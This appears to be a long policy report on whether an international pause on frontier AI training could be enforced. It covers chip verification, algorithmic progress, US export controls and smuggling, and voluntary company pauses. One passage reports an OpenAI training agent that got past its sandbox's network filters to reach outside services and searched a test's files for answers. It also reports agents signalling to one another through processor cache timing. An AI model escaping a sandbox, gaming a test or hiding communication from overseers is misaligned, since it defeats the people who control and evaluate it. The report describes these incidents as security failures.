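| Inference-only chips | Prevent frontier training | On sale for one small model | Unproven for frontier models |

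Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. They expect that until researchers make substantial progress, states could get round the chip features, network taps and sensors. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against people loyal to a secret project.

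*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets a high standard for proving that chips do only inference. Its author would want inspectors to do at least one of three things: account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes so that a hidden training run loses its progress, or recompute its outputs strictly enough that less than 0.01% of the capacity remains for smuggling out hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these requirements.

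AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments needn't wait for such tools. The United States and China could put inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could enter the buildings and read internal messages and work logs. This is convincing for known companies, since it would be hard to train a frontier model for months without leaving traces in the messages or logs. But the inspectors would not find an unknown site. Each country would also have to let its main rival read the messages of its most valuable companies, which both governments might accept only if they were badly frightened.

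If neither side trusted the monitoring, each could disconnect its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort, because it would also end the income from running existing models. A government could disconnect only some of its chips, such as those that inspectors could not monitor well, and keep using the rest.

Even perfect detection of training runs would come too late if a developer already had a dangerous model when the pause began. In that case, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), governments would have to concentrate on restricting inference. Inference would be much harder to police from outside, because a finished model can run on a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it.

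## Would cheaper training make a ban unenforceable over time?

Inspectors who could find a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's today might miss an equally capable one in a few years, because better methods and data would let it use far fewer chips. This steady improvement, called algorithmic progress, gradually weakens any limit that a law or treaty sets in chips or FLOP.

### The arithmetic

If the compute needed for a capability halves every h months, the amount needed after t months is

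C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is the amount needed now. Take a run that needs 100,000 chips, roughly what Astra's probably took. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated h at about eight months, using language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate about 550 chips would be enough after five years, and about 3 after ten. If h is 24 months, the run still needs about 17,700 chips after five years and 3,100 after ten. So in ten years a cheat might need a single server, or a site that draws three megawatts.

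The formula assumes that the run takes as long as before, but a cheat willing to wait could use a fifth of the chips for five times as long. It also covers only the compute needed to repeat an existing capability. If a dangerous model would take ten times Astra's compute, it would come within a cheat's reach 3.3 halvings later than Astra would, which is 2.2 years when h is eight months.

Chips improve too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Combined with an eight-month halving in the compute needed for a given capability, this cuts the capability's price by more than three-quarters each year. Governments could stop much of the hardware improvement by controlling chip factories, but that wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points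 out, inspectors would have to monitor a growing share of the world's compute, or a large share from the start.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates close to Epoch AI's, with halving times of six and seven and a half months. Other estimates are much shorter. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, wrote in February 2026 that his best guess was now a tenfold gain every year, or a halving every 3.6 months, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold a year (Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the halving time at two to three months, based on the least compute any developer needed to match each level of capability between 2023 and 2025.

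The newest estimate is slower still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four earlier estimates and got a halving time of about nine months, with a range of roughly four to twenty months. The main estimate in that pool is for the compute needed to run models, not train them, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a secret training run.

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and some of the trend lines are based on a handful of models. He also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would make its methods a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't that different.

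He thinks much of the gain came from better training data. Patel and Han support this with a small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, though they warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little. Some of the better data comes from stronger models, through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capability using 3% of the training compute. During a pause, someone breaking the rules could use distillation to reproduce the best permitted model with little compute, but would have no stronger model to copy. The fastest catch-up figures may therefore overstate how quickly a secret project could pass the frontier. However, Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

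### Do the gains depend on large runs?

A ban would also stop the large experiments that may produce much of this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Even with other improvements from the literature included, the total efficiency gain since 2012 was less than 100-fold at small scale, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate.

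The researchers then trained the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, and the older LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smallest runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for an efficiency gain of about 2.1-fold a year, which halves the compute needed every 11 months. They attribute 88% of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more as runs grow.

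*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, uses the same results to estimate a halving time of about 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with training runs growing as they did, but about 13 months if their size had stayed fixed. Forethought concludes that a firm cap on training runs would last longer than people had thought and that bans on research are less necessary. Similarly, in a theoretical model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

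Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The paper lists 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. By these estimates, half of them could have been developed with only eight H100 GPUs.

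These findings are compatible, because Barnett counted innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each one helped. Under a cap, researchers could still have ideas but would struggle to learn which ones work in a large model. Ho cites a GPT-4.5 developer who said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

It is harder to say how much a cap would slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their figures for frontier models are long extrapolations. They also left out the training in reasoning that has driven much recent progress. A pause would begin at a scale far above their experiments, where there may be good methods nobody has found yet.

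### The point where enforcement fails

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the size of training run below which an enforcement measure stops working. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones have no clear breaking point, so how long a ban can hold depends on the search for hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this kind of search stops working below roughly 10,000 H100s, for a site that nobody has deliberately concealed. A site of that size would be one of perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world that draw more than 10 megawatts. A site with 100 H100s would be one of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as it would. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

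If governments controlled the chip factories from the start, cheats could use only the chips they had already hidden. But those chips would become more useful every year. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every eight months, 1,000 hidden chips could do after 4.4 years what takes 100,000 today. The first count of chips would therefore matter more than any later search.

### Other ways round a limit on training

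Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that this would weaken rules based on the size of training runs. *Beyond Training* gives the hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts. The lower figure is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, doesn't count the computation used to run the finished model either.

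This loophole is less useful to a small secret site, because heavy inference also needs many chips. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

Distributed training would help a secret project more. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who links groups of 16 H100 chips, the most the draft treaty leaves unregistered, over household internet connections. A run on 100,000 chips would need 6,250 such groups, which would be very hard to keep secret. A run on 550 chips would need only 35 groups, plus extra chips to make up for the slow connections. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on unregistered chips, restricting their memory, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lowering the limit would bring many more harmless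 owners under inspection.

Developers who violate a ban can improve a published open-weight model instead of paying to train their own. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *The Closing Window* rates algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse.

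### Restricting the research

Governments could slow the fall in the compute needed for training by restricting the research that causes it. *The Closing Window* argues that a halt would need some limits of this kind to last more than a few months. That is plausible if the compute needed halves every two or three months, but less so if Forethought is right about fixed compute.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help countries check one another's compliance, but leaves open which research to forbid. To find secret projects, governments could pay whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families, run sting operations, and make short-notice inspections. Known AI companies would register research plans in advance, and software would scan their code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors wouldn't have to read everything.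 Inspectors could test new models for improvements that the permitted methods don't explain.

The draft treaty's check for unapproved methods in monitored training runs would also stop someone who found a better algorithm in a small secret laboratory from using it at a large declared site. They could still use it on hidden chips.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100 chips. Some of the measures aren't ready, and governments could misuse others to suppress dissent or legitimate research. The law might still deter most people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

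Automated research could undo that reduction. A secret project now needs scarce experts, but once AI can do the research, it would need only chips and a capable model. Tadepalli simulated AI progress with fixed amounts of compute and human labour, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the simulations leave out the compute needed for experiments, which might slow progress. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that the halving time would stay constant during a long pause.

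### Why a lower limit might last longer

Breakout time is how long a cheat would need to get from what the rules permit to something dangerous. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, this means governments should set the limit low enough to leave time to find and stop a cheat, even if models somewhat above the limit would be harmless.

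Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips five months to train with today's methods, and a cheater has 10,000 hidden chips. If methods don't improve, the run takes 50 months. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the cheater finishes soonest by waiting about 17 months and then training for about 11, which takes a little over 28 months in total.

Suppose governments had paused one halving earlier, when the same model would have needed twice the compute. If methods were frozen, breakout would take 100 months instead of 50. If methods kept improving, it would take only eight months longer, and since the pause would also have started eight months earlier, breakout would come on the same date. Pausing earlier therefore gains little unless research also slows. An earlier pause may itself slow research somewhat, because cheats would have weaker AI to help them.

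The same reasoning makes the draft treaty's low limit easier to defend. Astra took at least 400 times as much compute as that limit allows. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would take nearly six years before a training run at the limit could produce an equally capable model from scratch. Someone evading the ban might need less time if they started from open weights.

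Governments could try to lengthen the breakout time by deleting the strongest existing models, which would push everyone back towards the best open ones. But weights are easy to copy, and a country could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

### How many years might a ban hold?

The table shows how long it would take for a training run that needs 100,000 chips today to need only 10,000 or 1,000. Detection starts to fail at 10,000 chips, and a site with 1,000 looks much like an ordinary building.

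| Assumption about progress | Halving time | Until 10,000 chips suffice | Until 1,000 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's forecast for catch-up, 20-fold a year | 2.8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Ho's 2026 best guess for Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
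| Forethought's figure for fixed compute | 13 months | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| A slow case | 24 months | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| Research restrictions cut the 2024 rate to a tenth | 80 months | 22 years | 44 years |

The two fastest rates describe an industry with growing compute, open publication and stronger models to copy, and a ban would reduce all of these. The rates from 8 to 24 months seem more realistic for a ban that limited training but left research free. Such a ban might hold for two to seven years, or for four to thirteen if inspectors learned to find sites with only 1,000 chips. If a dangerous model took ten times Astra's compute, the ban would hold for another two to seven years. But if a government could already hide 100,000 chips, the ban might fail against that government from the start.

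Only restrictions on research could stretch this to decades. Even the table's 22-year estimate depends on progress falling in proportion to effort. Progress would probably fall by less, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, and automated research could make up for many of the people who stopped.

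## What have export controls on AI chips shown about enforcement?

No government has banned frontier training, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. These export controls are the closest existing example of a rule on who may build advanced AI, and like most plans for a pause, they depend on the narrow supply of chips.

### What the United States forbade

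The first controls covered all chips above certain performance levels. A year later the Commerce Department tightened and widened them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia, the main designer of the restricted chips, made weaker ones for China that complied with the rules, including the H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the US government began requiring a licence to export them in April 2025.

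In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), it would have limited even friendly countries such as Switzerland to importing the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each over three years. The government never enforced the rule.

The Trump administration lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025 and began allowing sales of weaker chips in return for 15% of the proceeds. By January 2026 it had agreed to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% cut, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, stayed banned. Little H200 trade followed, because American conditions made approval difficult and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy.

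In June 2026 the government extended the controls from chips to models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an order requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent banned chips in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November, a rule has required a licence for chips going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets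 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That many chips could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP in about six weeks.

Congress may soon tighten the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence legislation. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by allied countries' companies, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Chinese developers, support all three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but has not yet passed this one.

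An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some foreign data centres to use its own tracking software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress that week. The software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

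### How many chips leaked

The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The researchers lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells. The two methods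 gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and a blend gave 660,000.

Epoch AI compares its result with estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
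| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS. The research firm SemiAnalysis later gave a higher estimate, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to about 1.5 million chips if all of them are Blackwells. Nvidia has described the diversion in recent court cases as less than half of one percent, but that excludes any diversion that never reached a court. Customs records also suggest large-scale diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics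 of AI*.

The largest prosecution involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its senior vice presidents and two others over $2.5 billion of servers ordered through a company in Southeast Asia. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. The FBI says the defendants forged documents and set up fake equipment to pass audits (AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that labels were altered with a hair dryer (Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech*).

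Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging the export of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. In October 2026, American agents arrested a Californian businessman accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)).

Investigators do catch large schemes, but often late. The Supermicro orders ran through 2024 and 2025, and the charges came only in 2026. That is soon enough to punish someone, but probably too late to stop a six-month training run. The fake servers also show that inspectors who count machines without checking each chip's identity can count the wrong ones.

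### Using American technology without smuggling it

Chinese developers could use restricted chips without bringing them into China. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that by 2025 developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, later examined the published weights of leading Chinese models for signs of the hardware used to train them. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports that he found signs of Blackwell chips in models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though the chips may have been in foreign data centres. A White House adviser has said that Moonshot used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

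Chip controls do not stop distillation, because a developer needs no restricted chips for it beyond those it already has. The same Fox News page carries a headline about an American AI company that accused Chinese labs of using 24,000 fake accounts to extract its technology. Anthropic's later complaint about 151 million interactions suggests that the practice continued. Neither figure measures how much capability the labs gained. The attempt to control models in June cut off American users too.

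### What the controls did to China's supply

Despite the leaks, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips it makes itself. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will probably sell 5.9 million that year, and its chips are much faster, so Huawei's chips provide less than 4% as much total computing power. The main constraint on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory. Much of its recent production used South Korean memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled, and some of the circuits in its leading 2025 chip came from TSMC in Taiwan. If Huawei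 had only Chinese-made memory, the computing power it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The limits on lithography may last longer. China cannot buy EUV machines, and Epoch AI doubts that the country will have its own before 2030. SMIC can still make better chips with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but this is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

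The controls on chipmaking tools also leak. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment from Singapore and Malaysia have reached record levels while direct imports from the United States have fallen. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will overcome its main chip bottlenecks in 2027 or 2028. If that is right, the controls will have held China back for about five years.

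### The gap between the models

American developers have much more compute than Chinese ones, but their lead in capability is modest. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months, on an index that combines many tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. That is close to the average, so the gap does not seem to have widened much as the controls took effect.

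Other measures differ on how much this matters. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in performance (Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026)). A small difference in score can still take months to close, and it can hide a larger difference on hard tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 41 software flaws to exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most severe kind of attack, while the strongest American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven.

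### Delay, or a stronger rival?

Supporters say the controls have delayed China's progress in AI at a tolerable cost. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei could not close the gap even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. The cost to American business looks bearable so far, since Nvidia is still worth trillions of dollars even though it tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

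Huang has long argued that restrictions help Chinese competitors. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports him. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028 (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*).

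Chinese developers pay smugglers for AI chips, and resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so the controls have caused a real shortage. The ban on chips also sends customers to Huawei. Huawei can't raise its output much for now because it is short of memory, but the new customers' money could help it do so later. Limits on chipmaking tools and memory therefore matter more in the long run than the ban on chips.

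Even after Washington loosened the rules, Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after July 2025 and discouraged purchases of the H200, with some exceptions for large companies. This weakens Huang's case that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. But it doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because four years of them may have convinced Beijing never to rely on American suppliers again.

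On this evidence, the controls have clearly limited China's compute, but their effect on its models is much less certain. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, so the seven-month gap doesn't measure the delay they caused. Smuggling, rented chips, distillation and better methods may all have made up for part of the shortage. The claim that the controls hardened the rivalry is plausible but even harder to test, because relations were already bad, and the United States had put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019.

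### How far the comparison goes

A pause agreed by both governments would have advantages over these controls, which China never accepted. Selling restricted chips is legal in China once they have crossed the border, but under an agreement Chinese police would have to pursue the dealers. American officials now have to follow chips through shell companies in third countries, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the resources of BIS "extremely constrained". With an agreement, inspectors could count chips at the factory and visit data centres in both countries.

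But a pause would also have to meet a higher standard. Export controls can succeed if they leave a rival with much less compute, whereas a single forbidden training run might defeat a pause. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's stock, but that would be enough for two clusters about as large as the one that trained GPT-6 Astra. Each would need 100,000 Blackwell chips, or the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, since Epoch counts a Blackwell as roughly 2.5 H100s. Most buyers of smuggled chips have far fewer than that, but a government could gather them.

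A party could also decide later to cheat. Its own police would then ignore violations, much as China's do under the export controls, and the smuggling record would become a better guide to what would happen.

The controls also faced opposition in Washington, where Nvidia lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House support, to have an earlier chip bill removed from the defence legislation. The bill's sponsor says the company spent $5 million on the lobbying. A government that had agreed to a pause would face similar pressure from companies with even more to lose.

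## Can one company or one country pause alone?

A company can stop its own work without anyone's agreement, and a government can stop the companies on its territory without a treaty. Two leading AI companies held back part of their work in 2026. No country has halted frontier training, so the evidence about countries is all estimates.

### Promises to pause

No AI company paused after the open letter of March 2023. That September, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training stronger models if their dangers outgrew its safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Its 2025 version requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, even if the company never plans to release it. Twelve companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and Stelling, Murray and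 colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly rely on these policies.

Companies can rewrite these policies whenever they like. When OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025) accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did. In June, five days before releasing two new models, it called for leading developers in several countries to slow down or pause together, subject to verification. It added that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

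A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates Anthropic's reasoning with numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company leads, and 60% when anyone else does, the careful company makes things worse by dropping out. This is a reasonable argument against stopping permanently, but a much weaker one against stopping for a few weeks, because the company would still be near the front afterward.

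### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI had to apply its policy in August 2026. Just after dealing with the attack on Hugging Face, it determined on 7 August that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while other research continued.

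OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor far more of its training. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must now stop the activity if they can't rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill for the monitored work, an expense that continues after the pause.

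Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. A few days earlier, it had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pausing may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of them would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone.

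A second halt followed in September. On the 20th, an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then guessed that the task came from a known test and searched the test's files for the answer. It also found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run at once and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models.

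Training resumed on 1 October, so the wider halt lasted 11 days at most. Before restarting, OpenAI used its best hacking models to attack its own research systems. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) describes how agents also found they could pass messages to one another by altering a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI patched what it could, tightened its network and cut frontier training off from the live internet. It said it would not resume training the model that had escaped.

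Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI was dealing with the escape. OpenAI has since said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other companies followed comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's pause either, since the company was the source for what it had stopped and when.

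That may be changing. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, one of which, METR, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators. Another of the groups, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

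### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model until it had better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that it would wait beyond January if necessary. No escape or break-in prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei admits that this research will make up part of the lost time.

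Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The two figures are compatible because Amodei is measuring how late one training run starts, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives if all other research continues.

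Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on stronger ones. He estimates that if the company kept to this wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

Anthropic's sales hardly suffered in the short run, because it released two models on 9 November. It has put the general release of newer ones on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. An earlier delay may have hurt the company more. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos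 model from February to June.

Google kept going. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. A sceptic on LessWrong wondered whether it had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. But Anthropic told investors in October, before its shares went on sale, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real, though the disclosure gives little indication of how much work stopped. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could find out, if the company let them look and publish.

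### How long would an American halt last?

A law could stop all the American companies at once, so none could gain the kind of advantage that Google gained while Anthropic waited. The main worry would then be that China catches up. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, roughly twice as long as Scher and colleagues allow.

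The difference comes from how Chinese developers keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who keeps pace with less effort by riding close behind the leader, sheltered from the wind. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training materials for much less a few months after the Americans did. They would lose these advantages if American companies stopped.

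ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This estimate relies largely on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on past trends. The think tank estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about half. The evidence on distillation is thin, and the true figure could be quite different.

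During an American halt, Chinese developers could still learn from American models already on sale, but not from newer ones. Catching up should therefore take them somewhere between six or seven months, which is the present gap, and 13 or 14 months, which is how far they would trail without American models to learn from. The AI Futures Project's figure of a year is towards the top of that range.

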